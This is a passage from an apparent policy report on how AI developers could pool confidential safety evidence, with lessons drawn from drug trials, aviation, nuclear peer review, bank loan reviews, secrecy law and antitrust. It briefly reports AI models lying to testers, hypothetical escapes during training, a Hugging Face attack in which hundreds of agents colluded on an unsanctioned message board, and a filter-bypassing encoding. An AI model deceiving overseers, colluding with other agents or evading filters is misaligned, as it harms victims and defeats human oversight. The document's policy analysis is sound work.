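No single trial had settled the matter because the trials were too small. The average trial had about 183 patients. If they were split evenly between drug and placebo, one would expect three or four suicidal events in the drug group and about two in the placebo group. With numbers that small, the placebo group would have at least as many events as the drug group in more than a quarter of trials, and fewer than one trial in twenty would show a statistically significant difference. A company could therefore examine its own results honestly and miss the risk. With all the trials combined,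 the expected counts are roughly 88 and 44, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* adds that such trials usually exclude people who are acutely suicidal, which makes the events rarer still.

The companies had described similar events in different ways, so the FDA couldn't simply add up their figures. It had specialists at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing which patients had taken a drug. *How the evidence tipped SSRIs’ risk-benefit balance* (2004) concluded that the companies' previously unpublished studies had shown greater risks and smaller benefits for young patients than doctors had believed.

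In September 2004 the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the strongest kind the agency can require. A month later the agency announced in *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* (2004) that it was ordering one for every antidepressant. The order included drugs that weren't in the 24 trials, so the FDA was treating the danger as common to all antidepressants.

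That was cautious, but an average over nine drugs can hide differences between them. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, fluoxetine (Prozac) was the only antidepressant with evidence of some benefit in depressed young people, yet it got the same warning as the rest. An AI developer whose model was safer than its rivals' would have a similar objection to an industry-wide finding. The same paper cites an analysis that used different statistical methods and found 3% against 2%. Combining the trials therefore made it fairly clear that a risk existed, but left more doubt about its size.

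The FDA later reviewed trials in adults and found a pattern that no single trial would have revealed. For every thousand people aged 18 to 24, antidepressants led to five more cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than a placebo did, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. There was little difference among people aged 25 to 64, and there were six fewer cases per thousand among those aged 65 and over. Completed suicides showed no clear trend.

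It is much harder to say whether the warning helped patients. On the day the FDA announced it, the American Psychiatric Association said it might have "a chilling effect on appropriate prescribing" (PBS, 2004). Prescribing to young people fell, and researchers have argued ever since about whether more young people harmed themselves as a result. Some studies used drug poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts, which critics considered a poor measure. It is also hard to separate the warning's effects from those of the months of alarming publicity before it.

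*Duty to Warn* defends the warning as justified by the evidence. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, reads the evidence as showing that antidepressants don't increase suicide deaths among young people and are protective overall in adults. That doesn't contradict the 2004 finding, because suicidal thoughts can become more common without more people dying. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents*, said they combined 17 observational studies because earlier reviews had reached inconsistent conclusions. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new safety information for patients in October.

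So the FDA's analysis is good evidence that pooling can find a hazard each contributor has missed, but much weaker evidence that people act well on what a pool finds. A true warning about AI models could likewise lead developers to hold back useful products, or customers to switch to something worse.

### Confidential reports and flight data in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

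The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA knows a lot about aircraft and has no power to punish pilots. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Illinois has chosen nearly the opposite arrangement for AI incidents, which developers will have to report to the state's Attorney General, among others.

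ASIAS adds records that don't depend, as NASA's reports do, on what people notice, remember and choose to write down. According to ASIAS, the programme combines airlines' safety data with data from the FAA, manufacturers and public sources, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation keeps the airlines' data in de-identified form. The FAA pays for the programme. Business Aviation Insider describes MITRE as a trusted third party that reassures operators who worry about privacy.

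Since 2010 airlines have been able to compare their own performance with an anonymous average, according to ASIAS's *About* page. Suppose an airline's crews get a warning that they are too close to the ground on three of every thousand approaches. The airline's safety staff can learn little from that rate alone. If the average is one in a thousand, they know they have a problem, and they don't need to know which competitor is best or worst. Pooled data also helps small operators understand their own risks. Many don't generate enough data to do so alone, according to the business aviation association NBAA. Some had begun to join ASIAS by 2015 (Rosenkrans, *Peripheral Vision*, 2015).

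The programme's first study, finished in 2008, examined those ground warnings. The next year, a joint government and industry team used it to adopt three measures to keep crews from flying working aircraft into terrain. The pooled data clearly led to action, although this case doesn't show how many accidents the measures prevented.

In MITRE's own *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum credits ASIAS with transforming aviation safety. But in 2007, the year ASIAS received its charter, the joint team reported that the rate of fatal commercial accidents had already fallen 83%, so ASIAS can't have caused that fall. Any later improvement could also have come from better aircraft, training or airports. Operators joined at different times, so comparing their records of dangerous events before and after joining would be a much better test than the national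 accident rate.

#### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. FAA data had shown the danger for years. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that, in FAA records from January 2018 to February 2025, an airplane and a helicopter on the routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other on 4,067 occasions. On 348 occasions they came within 500 feet.

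The FAA mostly reviewed these encounters one at a time and asked whether someone had broken a rule, according to testimony in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Investigators also heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data in this airspace.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, mainly blamed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, the FAA's failure to review that route, and too much reliance on pilots seeing each other. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. The NTSB's proposed remedies include an objective definition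 of a close encounter and a public database of where such encounters happen.

This is the most worrying precedent for AI, because American aviation already had everything a new pooling body would try to build: a confidential reporting system, a trusted third party and a joint team. ASIAS had even launched a study of midair collisions in 2008. Aviation still needed someone to look at the 4,067 encounters together and have the authority to move the route. CAISI's testers, or the state offices that receive incident reports, could easily end up in the FAA's position if each report goes to a person whose job is to decide whether the developer complied.

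To encourage more sharing, the FAA finalised an order in October 2026 that generally shields safety information from public records requests when it is volunteered to a government and industry partnership (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The protection does not cover reckless conduct or deliberate falsification, and the FAA can still publish aggregated findings.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

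In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country has belonged to it since. *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives the most detailed account of how the institute works, though the institute wrote it.

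About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. Some are INPO employees and others are engineers and reactor operators on loan from other companies, so competitors' staff see how the plant runs. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and look for signs that managers have become complacent. The standards they apply go beyond what the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires. The company then receives a written report and a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin).

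The ratings began at a meeting of chief executives in 1983, when INPO gave each of them indicators for every station, including its overall assessment of the station's performance. Each executive could compare his plants with everyone else's and knew that the others could too. INPO's board then settled on an assessment after each inspection, which the team shares privately with the company's own chief executive. Members must keep the reports confidential, and a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from the public. Station staff can still compare their performance data with the rest of the industry's on INPO's digital platform, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

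INPO has no legal power over its members, but it can put growing pressure on a company that ignores a bad report. INPO's chief executive first speaks to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board of directors. The last step is suspension, which INPO has never had to use. Suspension would make insurance harder to obtain, and an American operator can't run a reactor without insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can check the inspection reports at INPO's office for anything that affects whether a member is insurable.

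INPO also runs an exchange of event reports that is close to full pooling. Stations must report problems, and they submit more than 2,000 entries a year, or 30 to 40 each, typically within 50 days of the event. INPO's analysts pick out problems that could happen elsewhere and warn all members. When one station found a scored cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, others inspected theirs before anything failed. Members must act on the recommendations in the most important warnings, and inspectors check that they have. During one such check, a team found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically.

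A legal duty to report doesn't seem to have stopped this exchange. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require a company to report to the NRC, it tells the company. If the company doesn't report it, INPO has to make sure someone does. This counts against the Frontier Model Forum's warning about such duties, although INPO's members already had a regulator on site and little chance of hiding a serious defect for long.

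The industry's record improved sharply. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the power it could have at full capacity all year, and had about six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven.

INPO attributes this to the industry's efforts, with INPO's support, but other things were changing at the same time. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO, the companies' safety culture, a strong NRC and the NRC's shift toward rules based on risk. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. The ratings don't show INPO's effect either, because the number of plants in the top two categories has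 stayed about the same while INPO raised its standards.

The inspections have also missed problems. In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. More than twenty years of peer review had not prevented the damage. INPO wrote up the event, and every American station carried out its recommendations.

### One rating for one loan

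Banks often share large loans because no single lender wants to risk a billion dollars on one company. Banks using different methods may rate the same loan differently, one calling it sound and another doubtful, and government examiners who visit the banks separately may also disagree. In 1977 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) set up the Shared National Credit review to deal with these disagreements, according to their *Bank Regulators' Data Show Continued Increase in Adversely Classified Syndicated Bank Loans* (2000).

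Each bank sends the regulators its loan data and its scale for rating borrowers. It also fills in a concordance table, such as the one in the Kansas City Fed's *OASIS Concordance Mapping*, which translates its grades into a common scale. The examiners can then compare how several banks rate the same borrower without making them all use one system. They rate the loan and send the rating to the participating banks they supervise. The FDIC's (2018) schedule for that year's third-quarter review had the examination beginning on 20 August and the results due on 2 October, about six weeks later.

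The single rating can be split. Examiners may pass part of a loan and mark the rest for special mention, which means it has potential weaknesses. The bank that manages the loan can appeal. In one case the OCC describes, the bank accepted a split rating after the 2018 review but argued that the examiners should have passed a larger part.

The programme covered about $6.9 trillion in commitments, of which 8.6% had potential weaknesses or worse, according to the report for 2025 (FDIC and OCC, 2026). The rate was 4.2% for commitments held by American banks and 24.2% for those held by investors that aren't banks. These figures measure the health of the loans, not whether the review leads banks to lend more wisely. A rise or fall in bad loans wouldn't show that either, because it depends heavily on interest rates and the state of the economy.

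Banks that share a loan all judge the same borrower, whereas each AI developer mostly judges its own model. The nearest equivalent in AI is a single model that CAISI, AISI, METR and the developer have all tested. In a review like the banks', reviewers could collect each tester's verdict, work out why the verdicts differ, and return one rating with the disagreement recorded. Rival developers would learn from the rating only if they received it too.

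### How well these cases fit AI

Individual antidepressant trials had too few patients to reliably detect small increases in risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, a trial needs roughly 1,100 people in each group, about twelve times as many as the average antidepressant trial had. An AI developer can run the same test on its model thousands of times in a day, so it can measure how often that model lies without its competitors' help. But it needs their help to find out whether a training method tends to produce models that lie, because each training run then counts as roughly one patient, however many times the staff test the resulting model.

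Serious incidents are scarcer still. Suppose five developers have each completed 20 comparable training runs in which no model escaped. At the 95% confidence level, one developer's record is compatible with an escape in as many as 14% of runs. Pooling all 100 runs lowers that limit to 3%, provided that all five companies would have noticed an escape. That is still uncomfortably high, and reaching it requires companies to report the runs in which nothing happened. Nuclear operators, with 2,000 reports a year, can look for patterns that AI developers won't be able to see for a long time unless they report near misses as well as serious incidents.

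AI products also change much faster. A pill contains the same molecule as it did in the trial, so the 2004 warning is still relevant to people taking it now. The FDA had an internal review of the trials by February 2004 and ordered the warning in October. Eight months would be far too slow for AI, and even a six-week review like the banks' would finish too late for some releases. A pool for AI should therefore concentrate on findings that remain useful after a model is replaced, such as a training method that encourages concealment, a monitoring arrangement that failed, or a trick that gets past many companies' filters.

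The lack of common measures looks easier to fix. All four industries faced it, and banking's solution would suit AI developers best because it doesn't require them to agree on anything first. A pooling body could ask each company to translate its own capability thresholds into a shared scale and include a few test results showing what each threshold means in practice. Some translations would be wrong, and developers would be tempted to make their own models look less dangerous. Examiners who saw the underlying results could correct the worst errors, as the FDA's specialists did when they reclassified the companies' descriptions of suicidal events.

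Legal compulsion mattered most where the evidence was commercially damaging. Drug companies probably wouldn't have volunteered unpublished trials that made their products look worse, but the FDA had them because it controlled access to the market. Airlines and nuclear operators contribute without a legal duty to join, but they have incentives that AI developers currently lack. A pilot who reports gets protection from a penalty, and a nuclear operator that drops out risks losing its insurance. A 2015 US law offers some legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, but an AI developer doesn't need an insurer's approval to launch a model. If lawmakers required insurance for the most capable models, insurers would have a reason to want pooled evidence and the power to demand it.

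Nuclear operators also had less reason than AI developers to fear losing customers to each other. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so one that admitted a fault didn't lose customers to a rival. INPO says that members kept sharing after parts of the market opened to competition, which is encouraging, but by then they had about two decades of practice. A business that loses confidence in one AI developer can switch to another within days. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, rivals might gain customers but also suffer from the damage to the industry's reputation, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

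That could change if governments or the public held all developers responsible for one company's failure. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, yet nuclear operators gave INPO access to their plants because they recognised that any one company's actions affected them all. They also funded INPO well, giving it a budget of $81.6 million in 2007, about eight times what CAISI has now.

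## How confidential evidence can be protected and still used

Nuclear operators let competitors' engineers inspect their plants on the understanding that the reports would stay confidential. An AI developer would want similar assurances, because disclosure could harm it in several ways. Competitors could learn its trade secrets, such as a training method they infer from an account of how the method went wrong. Attackers could exploit a hole in its safeguards. People harmed by a model could cite the company's own report in court to prove it knew of the danger. Regulators could act on the report, perhaps hastily. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), in which the non-profit sued for access to the government's rules on AI releases, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes in June 2026 to comply with the directive that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Customers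 could also read about the problem in the news.

The table shows roughly how much each available protection would reduce these fears.

| Protection | Trade secrets | Attackers | Lawsuits | Regulators | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US confidentiality law | Strong | Partial | None | None | Strong |
| US law on sharing cyber threats | Strong | Partial | Strong, for cyber threats | Partial | Strong |
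| Removing names | Weak | None | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Returning only a verdict | Strong | Strong | None | None | Partial |
| Delaying publication | Partial | Strong, if the developer fixes the flaw first | None | None | Partial |
| Computing on hidden evidence | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |

### American confidentiality law

Two laws provide most of the protection for confidential information that a company gives to a federal agency such as CAISI. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from outside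 the government.

The Trade Secrets Act also makes pooling harder. An official needs legal authority to give one developer's results to another, just as they would to give them to a newspaper. In Chrysler v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can supply that authority only if it rests on a power that Congress granted. Executive Order 14409 lets officials share cyber assessments with developers, but the order may not be enough by itself. The simplest solution is for developers to agree in advance on what the agency may tell the others.

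Courts define trade secrets narrowly in FOIA cases. A Department of Justice guide cites a 2001 ruling that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they concerned the finished product, not how the company made it. By that reasoning, a training recipe would be a trade secret, but test results, such as how often a model lies to its testers, would instead have to qualify as confidential commercial information to be protected.

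Safety reports can qualify as confidential commercial information, as a long dispute over INPO's reports established. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily. The courts agreed that the reports were commercial, although INPO is a non-profit, because releasing them could affect the fortunes of its member companies. They found it harder to decide whether the reports were confidential. Under a 1974 ruling, agencies had to show that disclosure would either make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. In Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that companies must provide, but let agencies withhold voluntary submissions that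 the company would not customarily make public.

The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for the amount each store had received in food-stamp payments. The Court ruled that "confidential" means private or secret. Information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. AI developers therefore don't have to prove that disclosure would hurt them, and they probably get the same protection whether they submit test results voluntarily or because a law requires it.

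The Court left open whether the government's assurance of secrecy is essential. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider it anyway, and says that without an express promise, a company can't normally expect secrecy for a kind of record the agency has released before. CAISI's predecessor published test results for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, so a developer would be wise to get the promise in writing.

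Some evidence might still fall outside the exemption. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington ruled that information must be commercial in itself, and that commercial consequences from its release are not enough. A requester could argue that an account of a model deceiving its supervisors fails that test. The information must also come from outside the government. According to Department of Justice training slides, a company's information still counts as coming from outside when an agency summarises or reformulates it. This should cover an aggregate result drawn from developers' reports, but it less clearly covers a score that CAISI's own staff produced by attacking a model.

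### The form of CAISI's agreements

The doubt about CAISI's own scores makes the legal form of its agreements important. NIST called the first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding normally records what the parties intend to do, and any confidentiality beyond what general law provides depends on its terms. When NIST announced the 2026 agreements, it didn't specify their form or any confidentiality terms.

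Federal statute sets the secrecy rules for a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory must not disclose the partner's confidential information. It can also withhold its own results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner produced them. CAISI already uses CRADAs for some research, so it could presumably offer one to any developer that doesn't have one.

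These rules do little to control where evidence goes within the government. CAISI officials now report informally to a White House office, so Exemption 4 would give little comfort to a developer that fears regulators more than rivals.

### Protection from lawsuits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers broader protection for one kind of evidence. It shields companies from lawsuits for sharing signs of cyber threats and ways to defend against them, exempts what they give the government from FOIA requests, and limits regulators' use of that information against them. The federal clearinghouse for software flaws, now called GOLD EAGLE, depends on these protections. A senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

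The protections in the cyber threat-sharing law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them. Banks, utilities and other industries want them to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Renewals of only a few months make it hard for developers to plan years of sharing.

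A trick for getting past a model's safeguards might count as a cyber threat under the 2015 law, but a finding that the model lies to its supervisors probably wouldn't. Congress could write a similar shield for AI safety evidence, but if it were too broad, developers would have less reason to heed warnings. In the earlier two-developer example, B delayed its launch because a warning on file raised its expected loss from 2 to 6. If courts couldn't consider the warning, B would earn 8 by launching alone and 5 by delaying, so it would launch. Developer A would then have no reason to report the hazard. The shield should therefore cover sharing a warning, but not a later decision to launch despite one.

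### Europe and Britain

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, as well as national authorities and others who help apply the law, to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only information they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion could be a problem for a pooling body, which may want to compare this year's incidents with those of three years ago. But the article lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could probably tell developers about a common hazard without naming the company that found it.

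No statute sets confidentiality rules for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), because Parliament has never passed a law establishing it. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its promises of secrecy rest on its agreements with developers and on general law. The Freedom of Information Act exempts information if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. It also exempts information if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless the public interest in release is greater. AISI can't force developers to hand over anything, which may make them more comfortable dealing with it. But ministers can change its purpose without a vote in Parliament, as they did in 2025 when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus more toward security.

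### Five developers and one average

Aviation's pooling schemes rely heavily on removing names. That works when dozens of airlines contribute, but it hides very little among about five developers.

Suppose five developers test their newest models for deception, and the models mislead their testers in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 16% of trials. The pooling body publishes only the average, 6%. Five results that average 6 add up to 30, and the first four add up to 14, so if those four developers share their results with each other, they can work out that the fifth developer's result is 16%.

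The developers may not even need to share results with each other to identify the missing one. Developers often publish test results in a system card at launch, and once four of the five have done so, anyone can calculate the fifth result from the average. That result may well belong to a shelved model, and the average would then expose the company with the most to lose.

Rounding helps only a little. If the body rounds the average to the nearest whole number, the total could be anywhere from 27.5 to 32.5, which still puts the fifth result between 13.5% and 18.5%. A series of averages can also reveal a company's result. If the first four developers average 3.5% in spring and a fifth joins in summer, any reader can work out the fifth developer's result from a new average of 6%, provided the other four results haven't changed.

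Statistical agencies often protect individuals by adding random noise to published figures, but those figures usually cover thousands of people, so each person has little effect on them. With only five developers, one developer's result can move the average by up to 20 percentage points, and noise large enough to hide that would also hide most findings.

Counts have a similar weakness. If all five developers report danger, or none does, each can work out from the count what every rival found. In the earlier example, where each signal is right 70% of the time, this happens in about 17% of cases.

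### Returning a verdict or publishing later

The body could instead announce only whether the average is above 5%. The four developers in the example would then learn that the fifth's result is above 11%, but not how far above. For yes-or-no findings, the body could announce only whether a majority indicates danger. Four developers who shared their findings with each other could then be sure of the fifth's only if they were split two to two, which happens about 26% of the time when each finding is 70% accurate.

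The body would also have to limit how many questions it answers. If it announced whether the average was above 5%, then 5.5%, then 6%, its answers would soon reveal the average. A verdict alone also doesn't show whether the result was narrow or unanimous. A separate category for close results would help, but it would reveal more about the confidential evidence.

Delaying publication protects mainly against attackers. The body can tell a developer about a flaw in its filters immediately and describe it publicly once the developer has fixed it. Software-security researchers commonly give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

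A delayed report can also cover more models. If each developer has contributed three models by the time the report appears, four developers can still calculate the fifth's average, but they can't tell which of its models did badly. A report delayed by six months would come too late for release decisions, so the body could give developers a verdict within days and publish a fuller account later.

### Tests inside secure hardware

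Developers don't want to give testers a copy of their models, and testers may not want to give developers their questions. A good set of questions about making pathogens could itself be dangerous, and a developer could train its model on the questions. Some processors can protect both the model and the questions by encrypting the memory in which a program runs, so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

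The developer and the tester agree on a testing program. The processor loads it and issues a digitally signed certificate identifying what it is running. Each side checks the certificate and then sends its encrypted secret. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result, such as a score, and erases everything else. A pooling body could use the same method to compare five developers' incident logs without reading them.

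In March 2026, CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement to study roughly this kind of testing with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when models, data or test questions must stay confidential. OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy, according to ExecutiveGov. This is close to what a pool would need. But the announcement gave no results or costs, and the uses it mentioned, such as measuring how much AI raises productivity, are quite different from deciding whether a model is safe to release.

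The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secrets from the protected memory of recent Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so neither the developer nor a rival should have sole control of the building that houses it.

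A developer could also cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it plans to launch. The program can record a digital fingerprint of the model, which an inspector could later compare with the released version. Human testers are harder to replace, because a fixed program that returns only a score can't adapt during a test. AISI's experts spent more than seven hours finding a way around one model's safeguards, presumably adjusting their approach as they saw its answers.

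### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another or to a pooling body. The simplest version adds numbers. Everyone agrees to keep only the last three digits of any total. The developer with the 16% result then splits 16 into five pieces: 412, 87, 930, 255 and 332. The first four are random, and the developer chooses the fifth so that the total, 2,016, ends in 016.

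The developer keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other four, who do the same with their own results. Each developer then adds up the five pieces it holds and announces the sum. The five sums add up to a number ending in 030, so the developers' results total 30 and average 6%. Anyone who holds only four of the five pieces of the developer's result, 16, knows nothing about it, because the missing piece could make the total anything.

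However, the four developers can still subtract their own results from 30 to work out the fifth's, because the method hides the inputs but not what the answer implies about them. The developers should therefore compare the hidden total with a threshold and reveal only the verdict, not the average. This takes more steps than adding, but ordinary computers can do it in seconds for five small numbers.

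Employers in Boston have already used the technique to measure pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls. But running a large AI model this way is extremely slow. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take almost five years. Even a method a hundred times as fast would need more than two weeks. For now, the technique is much better suited to combining test results than to running the tests.

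Hiding the inputs also makes lying easier, because a developer can enter 2 instead of 16 without anyone seeing it. One remedy is to accept only results that an outside tester has digitally signed. If CAISI had tested two of the models, AISI two and METR one, the developers could combine the signed scores without any tester learning the others' results. Each developer would still have its own records, which a court could order it to produce.

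### The case for publishing

This secrecy could hide poor testing as well as protect trade secrets. Five careless tests can produce the same reassuring verdict as five thorough ones, and outsiders can't tell the difference unless they know how the developers ran them. Anthropic's early evaluations omitted basic techniques, and outsiders know this only because the company published it.

In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy presents the response to the Hugging Face incident as a model of openness. OpenAI published its own report, and METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. The analysis showed how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Every developer could read both accounts, including developers that no evidence pool would admit. By contrast, Protect Democracy argues, people trying to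 prevent a repeat cannot find out whether the government's testing framework covers this kind of failure.

In the five-developer model, it makes no difference whether developers receive one another's signals from a confidential body or a newspaper, so publication could inform rivals just as well and also inform citizens. But the Hugging Face incident was an unusually easy case for openness. The victim had already gone public, and METR and Redwood could do their analysis only because OpenAI gave them private transcripts. A company that quietly shelves a model has much less reason to explain itself, and forcing it to publish could discourage it from testing.

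Some findings are also dangerous to publish. Immediately publishing the encoding that got past Anthropic's filters in 2025 would have warned other developers, but it would also have given anyone a way to get harmful questions past those filters until the company rebuilt its defences.

In its suit, Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, participants and terms, and the rules for granting access to models, but not for the government's classified tests or capability thresholds. On its web page about the suit, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the public shouldn't blindly trust an administration that has retaliated against AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists would also keep the tests classified, but wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to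 new models.

On 30 October 2026 the US government withheld all 30 records it had found on its AI pre-release review framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government used Exemption 4 only for 28 messages identifying trusted partners, whose names it said came from confidential customer lists. That argument has some precedent, since a court in 2015 allowed the Department of Homeland Security to withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme.

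The government cited national security, among other grounds, for withholding the seven-page framework itself, although a White House official had suggested in August that the document was unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims. Attackers and rivals seem unlikely to benefit from knowing who reviews a model, how long the review lasts or how a developer can appeal, so the case for keeping such rules secret looks weak.

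It is harder to decide whether to publish test methods. Publishing them lets outside experts find mistakes, but it also lets developers train their models to pass. A pooling body could keep current tests private and publish each one, along with the aggregate results, when it retires the test.

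## What antitrust law allows competitors to share

Antitrust law restricts how competitors act together, so it would apply to developers sharing evidence even if none of it leaked. The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Sharing evidence and agreeing to delay a release raise very different problems under that rule, though in 2026 companies and their critics often treated the two as a single request.

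### Section 1 and its two standards

Section 1 covers only agreements between separate companies. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra raises no difficulty if, as appears, OpenAI made it alone.

Courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two standards. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, which means illegal regardless of purpose or effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The choice of standard often decides the case, because companies can justify an agreement only under the rule of reason.

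The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose a court found that an unlawful slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies involved. In the earlier two-developer example, each company gained only 0.1 units from joining a pool, so a 1% chance of a 10-unit judgment would cancel the benefit.

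### Four acts in order of risk

| Act | Closest Supreme Court cases | What would make it riskier | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending evidence to a government body | Noerr (1961) | Companies agree with each other on how long to wait | Very low |
| Receiving an aggregate result | American Column (1921), Maple Flooring (1925) | The result names companies or comes with advice to hold back | Low |
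| Exchanging evidence directly | Container (1969), Gypsum (1978) | The evidence reveals launch dates or prices | Moderate |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Professional Engineers (1978), NCAA (1984) | The agreement has no time limit or covers models nobody has found dangerous | High |

A developer that gives CAISI its test results has not made an agreement with a rival. Competitors may also approach the government together. In Noerr, a case about railroads that campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint attempts to influence legislation. The antitrust risk arises when companies agree on the terms among themselves. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a hypothetical in which several developers would like to give the government more than 30 days to examine each new model. A company that did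 this alone would fall behind, but if the companies promised one another to do it, they would have agreed to delay their launches.

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1920s show what a pooling body may safely return to its members. In American Column, hundreds of hardwood mills sent their association detailed reports of sales, prices and stocks. The association sent back each mill's figures by name, and its statistician warned members not to produce too much. The Court found this arrangement illegal. It allowed the exchange in Maple Flooring, where flooring manufacturers sent in similar data but their association returned summaries that named nobody, and the members reached no agreement on prices or output. A pooling body for AI should therefore report what tests found and leave out any recommendation on whether to launch.

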